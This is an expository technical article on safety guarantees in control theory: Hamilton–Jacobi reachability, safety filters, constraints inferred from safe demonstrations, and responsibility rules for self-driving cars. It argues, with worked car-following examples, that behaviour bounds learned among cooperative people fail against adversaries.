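# Safety constraints learned around cooperative people, and how they fail against adversaries

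## What a safety guarantee assumes about other people

Machines that work among people follow safety rules, such as a minimum following distance for a car or a list of payments that a software assistant may not make. Nearly all of these rules work only if the people and machines nearby behave within a certain range. For example, a car travelling at speed a few metres behind another is safe only if the driver ahead brakes gently. An engineer who works out a rule by hand has to choose that range. A machine that learns the rule from examples takes the range from whoever appeared in them, mostly careful drivers, honest customers and programs built to work together, and usually nobody writes it down. Anyone who later behaves outside that range, on purpose or not, can cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

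Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has a precise way to state this dependence, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It treats safety as a game between two players. One player is the robot, car or program that has to stay safe. The other stands for everyone and everything the first does not control. Much later work builds on the version in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005). Its players are an evader and a pursuer, and its main example is a pair of aircraft that must not come too close.

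### The point of no return

The analysis starts from a **failure set**, the states in which the harm has already happened. A state, such as the positions and speeds of two cars, describes a situation in enough detail to predict from it. In the two-aircraft example from Mitchell and colleagues, the failure set contains every state in which the aircraft are less than five miles apart horizontally, the separation that US rules required.

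A machine can be outside the failure set now and still be bound to enter it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a drone that has not yet crashed but is flying at a wall too fast to stop or turn. The drone's state is in the **backward reachable tube**, the set of states from which the machine is no longer guaranteed to be able to avoid failure, given what the other party may do. It is called "backward" because the computation starts at the failure set and works back in time to the states that lead there. For the aircraft, the tube stretches many miles ahead of the plane and hardly at all behind it, because planes only fly forwards. All states outside the tube make up the **safe set**.

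The **behaviour bound** is the set of actions that the analysis assumes the other party may take. Engineers often include wind, worn motors and errors in their own model in the same set, since the machine does not control those either. The widest bound contains every action the other party is physically able to take, and choosing it is called the **worst-case assumption**. Designers can also choose a narrower bound. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), which applies the same mathematics to conversations with chatbots, gives the example of a bound that leaves out reckless acts by people who know what harm they would do.

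The symbols are short. Write F for the failure set and D for the behaviour bound. Let p be the robot's policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state, and let h be the other party's policy. H(D) is the collection of all policies h that only ever pick actions from D. Finally, xₜ is the state at time t when events start from state x. Then

Safe(D) = { x : ∃p ∀h ∈ H(D) ∀t ≥ 0, xₜ ∉ F }

The sign ∃ reads "there exists" and ∀ reads "for all". A state is safe if some robot policy keeps events out of the failure set, at all times, for every policy of the other party inside the bound. The tube is everything else. Whatever the robot does there, some permitted behaviour of the other party leads to failure sooner or later:

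Tube(D) = { x : ∀p ∃h ∈ H(D) ∃t ≥ 0, xₜ ∈ F }

The important part of the first formula is "∀h". Change it to "∃h" and the result is the **cooperative assumption** in its strongest form, in which a state counts as safe if some robot policy and some policy of the other party together avoid failure:

Safe-together(D) = { x : ∃p ∃h ∈ H(D) ∀t ≥ 0, xₜ ∉ F }

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to keep small drones and simulated air taxis apart. The tube for two drones contains only the states from which they would collide even if both did everything they could to avoid it. This is sensible for a fleet in which every drone runs the same software, but not once the airspace includes a drone that belongs to somebody else.

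A weaker cooperative assumption is that other people will do nothing too harmful, even if they don't help. The guarantee still applies to all actions in D, but D no longer includes the harmful ones. This assumption is easier to overlook because the formula still contains "for all" and so looks like a guarantee against everybody.

### Two cars and a five-metre gap

Two cars drive in a single lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). When the leader brakes, the follower continues at 20 m/s for half a second before its own brakes act, and then slows at 6 m/s². It cannot swerve. The gap it needs to avoid a collision depends on how hard the leader may brake, and that limit is the behaviour bound.

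Suppose first that the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². A car braking at a rate b from a speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so the leader can stop in as little as 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The follower travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before its brakes act and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m afterwards, for a total of 43.3 m. Once the leader brakes, the follower is faster than the leader until it stops, so the gap keeps shrinking until then. The follower therefore needs an initial gap of 43.3 − 25 = 18.3 m.

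Now suppose that the leader never brakes harder than 3 m/s². It takes 20²/(2 × 3) = 66.7 m to stop, much more than the follower's 43.3 m. The follower still needs a gap, because the cars can touch while braking even if their final positions look fine. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that a published formula for following distance missed this by comparing only the stopping points. So the calculation has to track the gap over time.

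- During the half-second delay the leader slows from 20 to 18.5 m/s and covers 9.625 m, while the follower covers 10 m. The gap loses 0.375 m.
- The follower is now 1.5 m/s faster, but it sheds speed 3 m/s² more quickly than the leader does. Their speeds match after another half second, in which the gap loses 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m.
- From then on the follower is the slower car and the gap grows.

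The follower therefore needs 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 m.

A gap of 5 m is safe under the bound of 3 m/s², with more than four metres to spare. Under the bound of 8 m/s², the same gap is deep inside the tube. If the leader brakes that hard, the cars collide about 1.3 seconds later at a closing speed of roughly 5.7 m/s (20 km/h), even with the follower braking as hard as it can. The two calculations differ only in their assumption about the driver in front.

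### The value function

Membership of a set is a yes or a no. To find out how close a state is to the edge, engineers compute a **value function**, which gives every state a number:

V(x) = maxₚ minₕ minₜ ℓ(xₜ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term ℓ(xₜ) is the safety margin at time t, measured as the distance to the failure set and negative inside it. For the two cars, it is the gap between them. minₜ takes the smallest margin over all times, because a single collision counts as failure. minₕ then picks the other party's permitted behaviour that makes this margin as small as possible, and maxₚ picks the robot policy that does best against that behaviour. V(x) is therefore the closest approach to failure when the robot acts as well as it can and the other party does the worst the bound allows. A state is safe if V(x) is zero or more, and in the tube if V(x) is negative.

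The cooperative version, which Choi and colleagues use, differs in one place:

V-together(x) = maxₚ maxₕ minₜ ℓ(xₜ)

The other party now picks whatever keeps the margin large. If two cars are 5 m apart, a helpful leader keeps up its speed, the gap never falls below 5 m, and the value is 5. If the leader may brake at up to 3 m/s², the value is 4.25. If it may brake at up to 8 m/s², the value is −13.3, which means the follower's stopping point would be 13.3 m beyond the leader's.

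A game also needs a rule about what each player knows of the other's actions. Mitchell and colleagues let the other player respond to the robot's current action, but not to its future ones. They deliberately gave the other player this slight edge because, if they had to err, they preferred a tube that is somewhat too large to one that is too small.

### Widening the bound

When the bound widens, the tube grows or stays the same. Suppose a bound D′ contains every behaviour in a bound D. A robot policy that avoids failure against everything in D′ also avoids failure against everything in D, so every state that is safe under D′ is safe under D. Every state in the tube for D is therefore also in the tube for D′. The value function gives the same result, because the minimum over D′ is never higher than the minimum over D.

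Under the strong cooperative assumption, the direction reverses. There, h comes with a "max", and a maximum over a larger collection is never lower, so the situation looks safer in the analysis when the other party has more ways to help. A faster and more agile neighbour therefore shrinks the tube, whereas it would enlarge the tube if the analysis did not assume it would help.

In the car example, the required gap climbs steeply as the assumed bound on the leader's braking rises. The gap is 3.75 m for a bound of 5 m/s², 10 m for 6 m/s², and 22.9 m for 9.8 m/s², which is the acceleration of gravity and about the most that ordinary cars can manage. If the leader hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the gap must be 43.3 m, the follower's entire stopping distance. More complicated machines show the same effect. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set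 Propagation* (2023) computes the set of states from which a hovering four-rotor drone can reach safety, and that set shrinks as the disturbances grow.

If other people may act as adversaries, it can be impossible to guarantee safety at all. In an example from *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a self-driving car has a safe strategy with one human driver in front of it, but loses it when a second appears behind. If both drivers may act as adversaries, the car is not guaranteed to be safe in any state. More generally, *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives conditions under which disturbances are too large for any controller to keep a linear system within its limits.

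A pessimistic guess at a single number can make a system less safe. The argument above applies only to assuming a wider set of possibilities that still contains what actually happens. Commands suited to a slippery road, for example, can carry a vehicle off course on a road that grips well. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a vehicle whose safety calculation assumed a single value for the grip of the road. With the right value, the vehicle completed all its runs. When the true grip was 0.92, it left its corridor in 43% of runs if the assumed value was 0.20 too high, and in 40% if it was 0.20 too low.

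### The safety filter

Knowing the safe set is useful only if something keeps the machine inside it, usually a **safety filter**. The filter lets the ordinary controller operate and overrides an action only when that action would take the machine out of the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure; for the following car, it is full braking. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the controller's proposed action. An intervention scheme allows the action if it would and replaces it if not.

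The filter is attractive because it works with any ordinary controller, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. If the machine starts in the safe set and the filter blocks every action that fails the check, the machine stays safe. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter built on the largest possible safe set is the least intrusive, because it changes only actions that would immediately take the machine out of the set.

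Engineering details can spoil this. A filter that switches abruptly to full braking at the edge of the safe set can make a vehicle jerk back and forth there, so many designs instead compute the smallest correction that keeps the action acceptable. The theory also assumes that the filter can act at any instant, but a real controller acts in steps. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows that a robot can be outside the tube at one step and inside it at the next. Enlarging the tube by the distance the robot could cover in a single step fixes this.

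But no refinement of the filter removes the dependence on D. Suppose the following car's filter assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At a gap of 5 m the filter does nothing, which is correct under that assumption, and it would let the gap shrink to 0.75 m before intervening. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the filter detects the problem and applies the fallback at once, but the cars still collide, even though every component has worked as designed. The filter gives no earlier warning because the computed margin stays comfortably positive until the leader brakes harder than the calculation allowed.

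### Why engineers stop short of the full worst case

Engineers rarely make D as wide as physics allows, mainly because doing so leads to **over-caution**, the loss of usefulness when a system guards against behaviour that rarely occurs. A robot that never moves avoids running into anything, but Hsu and colleagues remark that some customers would return it. Early robots froze in crowds because every path forward might in principle have led to a collision. Early self-driving prototypes sometimes found no gap that met their safety criteria on a moderately busy motorway, and took the next exit instead.

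In the car-following example, allowing for the worst case reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. A lane of cars 4.5 m long, travelling at 20 m/s, carries about 3,150 cars an hour when the gaps are 18.3 m. If every driver leaves room for the car ahead to stop instantly, the gaps grow to 43.3 m and the lane carries about 1,500. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that a single worst-case distance would have to be long enough for an icy hill, and that few people would want to use a car that kept that distance on dry, flat tarmac.

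Not everyone accepts that planning for the worst case is very restrictive. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, design filters for groups of robots that cannot tell each other what they are about to do, so each robot allows for the worst action that any of the others might take. They expect this to restrict a robot noticeably only near unsafe states. That seems right for robots with plenty of room, but ordinary motorway traffic spends much of its time close to the edge of the worst-case safe set. A harder problem is that sometimes no action passes the worst-case check. Each robot then falls back on staying close to a plan that is known to be safe for the whole group, within an equal share of the available margin. This second guarantee assumes cooperation, because it holds only while every robot keeps to its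 share.

Some over-caution has nothing to do with other people. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) counted the safe actions that different filters blocked and the goals that a simulated planner missed as a result. The filters assessed safety from a compressed description of images. One filter used a description from a separate network trained to tell safe from unsafe, and it blocked fewer safe actions than the others. It prevented most contacts, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did without a filter. However, the test used only one simulated environment, and more runs ended in contact with a wall under this filter than under the others. The result still suggests that poor perception causes part of the lost usefulness, and that engineers can recover that part without trusting other people more.

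Limited computing power is another obstacle to modeling adversaries, and perhaps one that people mention too rarely. The standard method works on a grid of states, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Among the works tabulated in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), the analyses with an adversarial disturbance handle at most ten variables. Those that handle forty or more use learned approximations and either leave the adversary out or replace it with random noise. So an analysis can omit the opponent because including it would take too much computation, without anyone having decided that other people are harmless.

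### Where the assumption comes from

If guarding against the full worst case is impractical, the guarantee has to rely on a narrower bound on other people's behavior, and how that bound is chosen matters a good deal.

Someone can choose D and **write it down**. Carmakers call the full list of such conditions the operational design domain, which covers roads and weather as well as the behaviour of nearby traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), which describes an automatic braking system, does this well. It guarantees that a car will never hit the one in front from behind, provided the car in front brakes no harder than a stated maximum. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows that many safety rules for driving differ only in a few such assumptions. The strictest rule treats the other car as an opponent that may do anything it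 physically can. Another assumes both cars brake at a fixed rate, and a third assumes both keep their present speed and steering.

A written bound can still be wrong. Koopman and colleagues list ordinary reasons why a car may brake harder than expected, such as better tyres, upgraded brakes and the driver's leg strength, and they warn that any particular limit may hold most of the time but not always. But a regulator can ask why a written bound is 8 m/s² and not 9, and after a crash an investigator can check whether the lead car exceeded it.

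D can be **estimated from data** on what people do. Leung and colleagues propose this because the right limits depend on circumstances. In one example, a car joins a motorway on which another is already travelling fast. Because the joining driver has to give way, the researchers' calculation allows the car on the motorway less braking and steering, which changes the shape of the unsafe region considerably. They set those limits by hand and suggest that later systems could learn them. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) takes up the idea. Leung and colleagues doubt that logs of past trips are enough, because logs record what drivers did, not what else they might have done. People who deliberately cause trouble hardly appear in such data, so a bound that fits the data closely leaves out their behaviour.

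**Left implicit in training.** In this case nobody chooses D. Suppose a company trains the following car by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for each crash, and the simulated leaders never brake harder than 3 m/s². A gap of 1 m then never leads to a crash, so training doesn't discourage it, and a short gap gets the car to its destination sooner. The finished controller behaves as if it had been designed for a bound of 3 m/s², but that figure appears nowhere in its code, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal it. To find the bound, a tester has to use a leader that brakes harder. Learning from people's good examples can hide an assumption in a similar way. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a constraint inferred from safe demonstrations depends on the dynamics of the system that produced them.

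## Constraints inferred from safe demonstrations

A household robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table, but few owners would think to write that rule down. **Inverse constraint learning** infers such rules from examples of experts doing tasks safely. The examples contain no accidents, so the method relies on what the experts avoided. If an expert repeatedly passes up a quicker way to do a task, a constraint probably forbids it.

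### A game between two learners

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set this up as a game between two programs. A policy learner controls a simulated robot and maximises its reward, a known score for progress on the task. A constraint learner chooses a rule from a large set of candidates, each of which puts a cost on some states. The game runs in rounds:

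1. The constraint learner starts with an arbitrary rule, for example one that forbids nothing.
2. The policy learner finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current rule.
3. The constraint learner compares that policy with the experts and picks the rule that charges the policy the most relative to them.
4. The policy learner trains again under the new rule, and so on.

Suppose the task is to cross a garden and the experts always walk round the flower bed. The first policy goes straight through it, because nothing forbids that yet, so the constraint learner adds a constraint against crossing the flower bed. The next policy may wade through the pond instead. The rounds continue until no forbidden shortcut is left open.

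Let R(p) be the average reward of a policy p, C(p) its average cost under a rule C, and e the expert's policy. The two programs are then solving this problem:

maximise R(p) subject to C(p) ≤ C(e) for every candidate rule C

The robot should collect as much reward as it can while being at least as safe as the expert under every candidate rule, including the true rule if it is among them. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the learned rules yields a policy that collects no less reward than the expert and breaks the true rule at most slightly more. The learned rule may still be wrong, but they regard exact recovery as a distraction in realistic problems because it requires such strong assumptions. The robot's and the expert's violations are both averaged over what happens in the training environment, so if other people appear there, "as safe as the expert" means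 as safe among those people.

### Why the result is a tube

Qadri and colleagues show that the learned rule marks the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set, such as the places where a car is touching a tree.

The argument starts with a lemma about two experts who both maximize reward, one while staying out of the failure set and the other while staying out of the whole tube. Their best policies are identical, because an expert who enters the tube will eventually fail, and an expert who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set inside it. The two experts therefore produce the same demonstrations, and no number of demonstrations can show which constraint they were following.

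The theorem adds that, under ideal conditions, a single round of the game recovers exactly the tube. In that round nothing is forbidden yet, and the policy learner's robot visits every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint learner then trains a classifier to tell the robot's states from the expert's, and the best possible classifier gives a state x the score

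c(x) = log( ρ_robot(x) / ρ_expert(x) )

where ρ measures how often each of them visits x. Inside the tube the expert's ρ is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside the tube both values are positive and the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the tube.

The proof assumes an expert that visits every safe state. The expert does so because both it and the policy learner receive a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, which makes them try every permitted course of action now and then. Real drivers don't behave this way, and Qadri and colleagues accept that such full coverage is hard to guarantee. With many tasks, the demonstrations only need to cover the safe states collectively, provided that the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. The proof also assumes a perfect solver, which always finds the best policy and the best classifier.

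### The test with two simulated cars

To see what happens with an imperfect solver, Qadri and colleagues used a Dubins car, a simple car model whose state is its position and heading. The car had to get past a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed it at up to 0.6 units of speed along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. An agile version could reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance could push it. A non-agile version could reverse at only 0.1 and turned more slowly. The agile car's tube is therefore hardly larger than the obstacle, while the non-agile car's tube extends well beyond it.

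For each car, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and ran the game for five rounds. They also computed the true tubes with a standard solver on a grid of eight million states. The region learned from each car's demonstrations resembled that car's true tube, and they attribute the errors to parts of the state space that the experts seldom visited. They did not use more tasks because every task needs its own reinforcement learning run in each round.

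This is good evidence that the learned region depends on the car, but weaker evidence that it matches the tube closely. The comparison with the tubes is mostly visual and depends on a cut-off. The researchers counted a state as unsafe when the network's output, which runs from −1 to 1, exceeded 0.6. They also chart accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over three runs. The researchers cite these scores to support the match with the tube, but the chart's caption describes a comparison with the true failure set, which is quite different from the tube for the non-agile car.

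The result explains why earlier researchers could mistake the learned set for the failure set. They often tested on agile robots, for which the two sets are nearly the same.

### From clumsy robots to gentle people

The two cars have different capabilities but face the same range of disturbances. The theorem also suggests what should happen if the robot stays the same and the people around it change, though this is an inference that Qadri and colleagues do not test.

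In their mathematics, other people's actions are part of the disturbance. Suppose the experts met only gentle people and stayed safe against everything such people do. The experts then kept out of the tube for gentle behaviour, but they entered states from which a hostile person could have forced a failure, because nobody hostile was there. The learned set is therefore the tube for gentle behaviour, or the gentle tube for short. It depends partly on the people who happened to be there, as well as on the road or the room.

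Whether this holds exactly depends on what the experts guarded against, which may differ from what they encountered. A driver who always leaves room for an emergency stop does so even when nobody brakes hard, so a set learned from such drivers is larger than the gentle tube. Reckless experts make the learned set smaller. The lemma treats failure as certain once the robot is in the tube, but when the danger comes from other people, failure follows only if someone does the harmful thing. An expert who took a chance and came to no harm leaves a safe demonstration that runs through the tube, and the constraint learner then counts those states as safe.

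### Two ways to use the learned set

An engineer can have a safety filter intervene at the boundary of the learned set. Against an adversary this set is too small, like the one in the car-following example, where the filter assumed gentle braking.

The engineer can also treat the learned set as a new failure set and compute a tube around it under the worst-case assumption. Doing so does not add a second safety margin on top of the first.

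Let F be the failure set, G the gentle tube and A the adversarial tube, meaning the tube of F under the worst-case assumption. Then

F ⊆ G ⊆ A

G contains F because every tube contains its failure set, and A contains G because widening the behaviour bound never shrinks a tube. Let A(G) be the worst-case tube when the robot must avoid G instead of F. The claim is that A(G) = A.

- **A(G) contains A.** The robot now has more states to avoid, since G contains F. A state from which an adversary can force the robot into F is also one from which the adversary can force it into G.
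- **A contains A(G).** Take any state outside A. From there, some policy keeps the robot out of F forever, whatever an adversary does. The same policy also keeps the robot out of A. If it ever let the robot enter A, the adversary could switch at that moment to the behaviour that forces a failure, and the policy would not have been safe after all. Since G lies inside A, the policy keeps the robot out of G too, so the state is outside A(G).

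The new computation therefore recovers the full adversarial tube, although no demonstrator met an adversary. This result requires that the robot is the same as in the demonstrations, that gentle behaviour is a subset of adversarial behaviour, that the adversary can change its behaviour at any time, and that the computation has no time limit. If the computation covers only ten seconds, applying it on top of a tube can cover up to twenty seconds and give a larger set.

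The argument holds for any learned set that contains all of F and nothing outside A, so G need not be exactly the gentle tube. Sets learned from cautious experts and from reckless ones can both meet this condition, so the second use tolerates errors that would spoil the first.

| The learned set | As a filter boundary against adversaries | As a failure set in a worst-case computation |
|---|---|---|
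| is exactly the gentle tube | too small | gives the adversarial tube |
| leaves out part of the failure set | too small, and may fail even among gentle people | may be too small |
| includes states that are safe even against adversaries | blocks safe states, and may still be too small elsewhere | too large |

By the same reasoning, a constraint learned on a moderately agile robot need not make a non-agile one too cautious, contrary to what Qadri and colleagues conclude. The moderately agile robot's tube lies between the failure set and the non-agile robot's own tube, so a fresh computation for the non-agile robot gives exactly that robot's own tube. They are right about transfer in the opposite direction, because a constraint learned on a non-agile robot contains states that an agile one could escape from, and no later computation removes them. They suggest learning from several robots with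 different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids, which should come closer to the true failure set.

The recomputation requires someone to supply a model of how the robot moves and decide what an adversary can physically do. Inverse constraint learning is attractive partly because it seems to avoid this kind of work. But the recomputation puts the bound on the adversary's behaviour in writing, where others can check it.

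### What nobody visited

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the experts went everywhere they safely could. When demonstrations are limited, a state may be missing from them because it is dangerous or because nobody had a reason to go there.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay measured this ambiguity in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), using a grid of 25 squares with a hidden U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstration, about 33.5 million sets of squares could be the forbidden one. Each demonstration shows that the squares on its path are safe, and four demonstrations reduced the possible sets to 256. They then listed the shorter paths that the expert had not taken. Each of these must contain at least one forbidden square, which reduced the possible sets to three. No further task could distinguish between those three, because every informative shortcut crosses both of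 the squares that remain uncertain.

Safe demonstrations provably reveal at most the outer shell of a forbidden region, as thick as the greatest distance the robot can move in one step. Any path that goes deeper must first cross the shell, which is enough to explain why the expert refused it. This limit is usually harmless, since the robot can't get inside without crossing the shell either.

Constraints learned from a single task tend to forbid too much. Kim and colleagues point out that the constraint learner is rewarded for forbidding every state the expert did not visit. In their maze experiment with ten routes, a constraint learned from one route included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten, while training on all ten together approximately recovered the real walls. Their condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many different experts as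 there are combinations of state and action, each held back by the constraint. A robot with four possible moves on a 25-square grid would need a hundred experts.

Adversaries cause a different problem, because the policy learner trains around the same cooperative people as the experts. If no pedestrian in the simulator ever runs at the robot, neither the experts nor the policy learner visits such a state, and the score c(x) becomes the logarithm of zero divided by zero. The network still outputs a number there, but no data support it. This can also invalidate the recomputation, which needs the learned set to contain every failure, including a collision with someone who is running. A simple precaution is to add to the set by hand every failure that engineers can name, such as any contact with a person. The argument remains valid after these additions, because true failures always lie inside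 A.

*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) comes closest to the situation with other people. It infers collision-avoidance rules from demonstrations in which several agents move around each other. Each agent keeps to the rules and follows the best path it can find nearby, given the others' paths. The method keeps every version of the rules that fits the demonstrations, rather than committing to one estimate. A plan counts as safe if all versions allow it, unsafe if all forbid it, and undetermined otherwise. In one experiment, plans based on a single best guess were unsafe, while plans that all the remaining versions allowed were safe.

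Zhang and colleagues also prove that demonstrations cannot reveal a rule that never restricts anyone. If the other rules already keep the agents well away from a limit, the demonstrations look the same for many values of that limit. Among gentle people, a distance that matters only when someone lunges at the robot is probably such a limit, and more demonstrations from the same people would not reveal it.

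### Recent attempts to fill the gaps

Newer methods try to learn about unvisited states without sending a robot into danger. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use the demonstrations to build a model of how the robot moves. They then alter the expert's actions slightly and use the model to predict the results. If an altered version would have earned more reward than the expert did, they conclude that it must break the hidden rule. This follows only if the expert did as well as the rule allows and the predictions are right.

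In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions this method learned had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method reached 0.43, even though it also had examples from policies that might break the rule. On five simulated robots, the new method cut violations by 35% to 97% relative to the earlier one. For one four-legged robot, they fell from about 88 steps per 1,000 to about 3. However, the method alters only the robot's own actions, so if it learned its model among gentle people, the futures it simulates would presumably contain gentle people too.

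In unfamiliar states, a robot can also be too cautious or take too much risk. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise methods that rate a whole path by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are safe. A path of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, is rated only 37% safe, so a robot can become very cautious. It may also pass through states it knows little about if the reward is large. Their method rates each step separately. It limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar state by comparing that state with the nearest demonstrated one, and favours actions that lead back to familiar states. That could help a robot that someone has pushed off course, but the familiar states are only known to be safe around the original demonstrators.

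Another approach is to collect better demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) argues that existing methods may need a large number of them, and uses active learning, in which the learner helps choose its own examples. To cover hostile behaviour, the learner would also have to help choose who else is present. Releasing demonstrations also carries a risk, because safe examples can help an attacker make a robot behave unsafely, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

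Robots can also learn constraints from each other while they work. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots carry an object together, and each knows of obstacles that the others cannot see. A robot compares the action its teammate planned with the action the teammate's safety filter substituted, and infers the obstacle's location from the difference. In 100 simulated runs, the robots discovered 90% of the obstacles and averaged 0.1 collisions per run. The filter has to intervene early for this to work. With a filter that acted only at the obstacle's edge, the robots discovered 19% of the obstacles and averaged 5.6 collisions per run, mainly because the teammate often swerved only after the other robot had hit something.

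The method relies on honest teammates, since a robot that swerved for no reason could make the others infer an obstacle that isn't there. Nguyen and colleagues are more careful about other teams, and have each team enlarge its safety distance to allow for another heading straight for it at any speed up to a stated maximum. In their simulations the maximum always held, because every robot's own filter also limited its speed.

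## Self-driving cars that count on other drivers to do their part

On a busy motorway, a self-driving car usually has one human driver in front of it and another behind. *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* found no guaranteed safe state in this situation when both drivers are adversaries. The middle car can brake and accelerate harder than either neighbour, at up to 2 m/s² against their 1.5 m/s², but in a single lane this doesn't keep it safe, because the amount of free road between the front and rear cars depends only on those two drivers. Suppose all three cars travel at the same speed, with 40 m of free road between the outer two. If the front driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² while the rear driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the free road disappears in about 5.2 seconds, wherever the middle car is.

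The researchers recover some safe states by assuming that the rear driver partly cooperates. This driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in which people slow down as they close in on the car ahead, and only the reaction time in that formula may take its worst value. The front driver may still do anything within the limits. The researchers warn that the formula will sometimes fail to describe real drivers. For example, it leaves out anyone who keeps accelerating as the gap closes, whether from anger or to see what the self-driving car will do.

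### Duty of care as a formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the same surrounded car. It cannot ensure that nobody hits it, and a car that always avoided being surrounded could not use a motorway. They therefore give up on absolute safety and set out a careful driver's duties to others. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), come from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the rules would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them.

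RSS is the fixed-braking rule in the comparison by Leung and colleagues. If reaction times are ignored, its behaviour bound contains a single braking action for each car, and a state is unsafe only if the cars would collide even if both took that action.

A car that follows the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules can still crash, but only if someone else breaks them. The rules are therefore better at determining who is to blame than at preventing collisions.

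### Learning who gives way

Hand-written rules work poorly where custom decides who gives way, such as when two drivers want to swap lanes. Leung and colleagues propose learning limits on each driver's actions, which could capture such customs. In one of their hand-made examples, the limits depend on speed. A car at top speed keeps only 20% of its steering range, and a car at its lowest speed keeps only 20% of its acceleration range. These limits noticeably change the unsafe region.

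Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, learn each driver's share of the effort from recordings of real traffic. They use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The safety rule limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. Each car's action pushes h up or down. Let eᵢ be the push from car i, and let E be the total push that the N cars need in order to satisfy the rule. Each car then has to supply

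eᵢ ≥ E/N + γᵢ, where γ₁ + … + γ_N ≥ 0

The number γᵢ sets how far car i's share is above or below an equal split. The γs add up to at least zero, so if every car does its part, the pushes add up to at least E and all the cars stay safe.

Suppose a following car and its leader need a total push of 4. If custom puts more of the duty on the follower, with γ = 1 for the follower and −1 for the leader, the follower must supply 3 and the leader 1. If the leader instead brakes sharply and supplies −2, the follower must supply 6, which is twice what it planned for and possibly more than its brakes can deliver. Under the worst-case version of the rule, the follower would have kept enough distance to cope alone.

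The method fits the shares by finding the γs closest to an equal split that are consistent with what the recorded drivers did. In its exact form, it can't demand more of a driver than the least helpful recorded driver gave in the same situation, which makes the learned share a behaviour bound. The practical version turns the consistency requirement into a penalty, so it can ignore a rare bad driver if that improves the overall fit. Cosner and colleagues also point out that recordings don't show whether a driver slowed down out of duty or because they wanted to.

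A related method measures responsibility by how far drivers depart from what they would have done anyway. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, model two drivers as if they jointly solved this problem, apart from some small correction terms:

minimise w₁(u₁ − a₁)² + w₂(u₂ − a₂)² subject to the safety rule, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here a is the action a driver wants to take and u is the action the driver actually takes. A larger weight w penalizes the difference between them more heavily, so it means the driver has less responsibility. Suppose two approaching drivers must together give up 5 m/s of speed, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. In the solution, the first driver gives up 1 m/s and the second gives up 4 m/s.

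A program finds the weights by starting from a guess, solving the problem for each recorded moment, comparing the answers with the drivers' real actions, and adjusting the weights to shrink the difference. A neural network can make the weights depend on the cars' positions and speeds. The recordings don't contain the wanted actions, so Remy and colleagues wrote a formula for them by hand.

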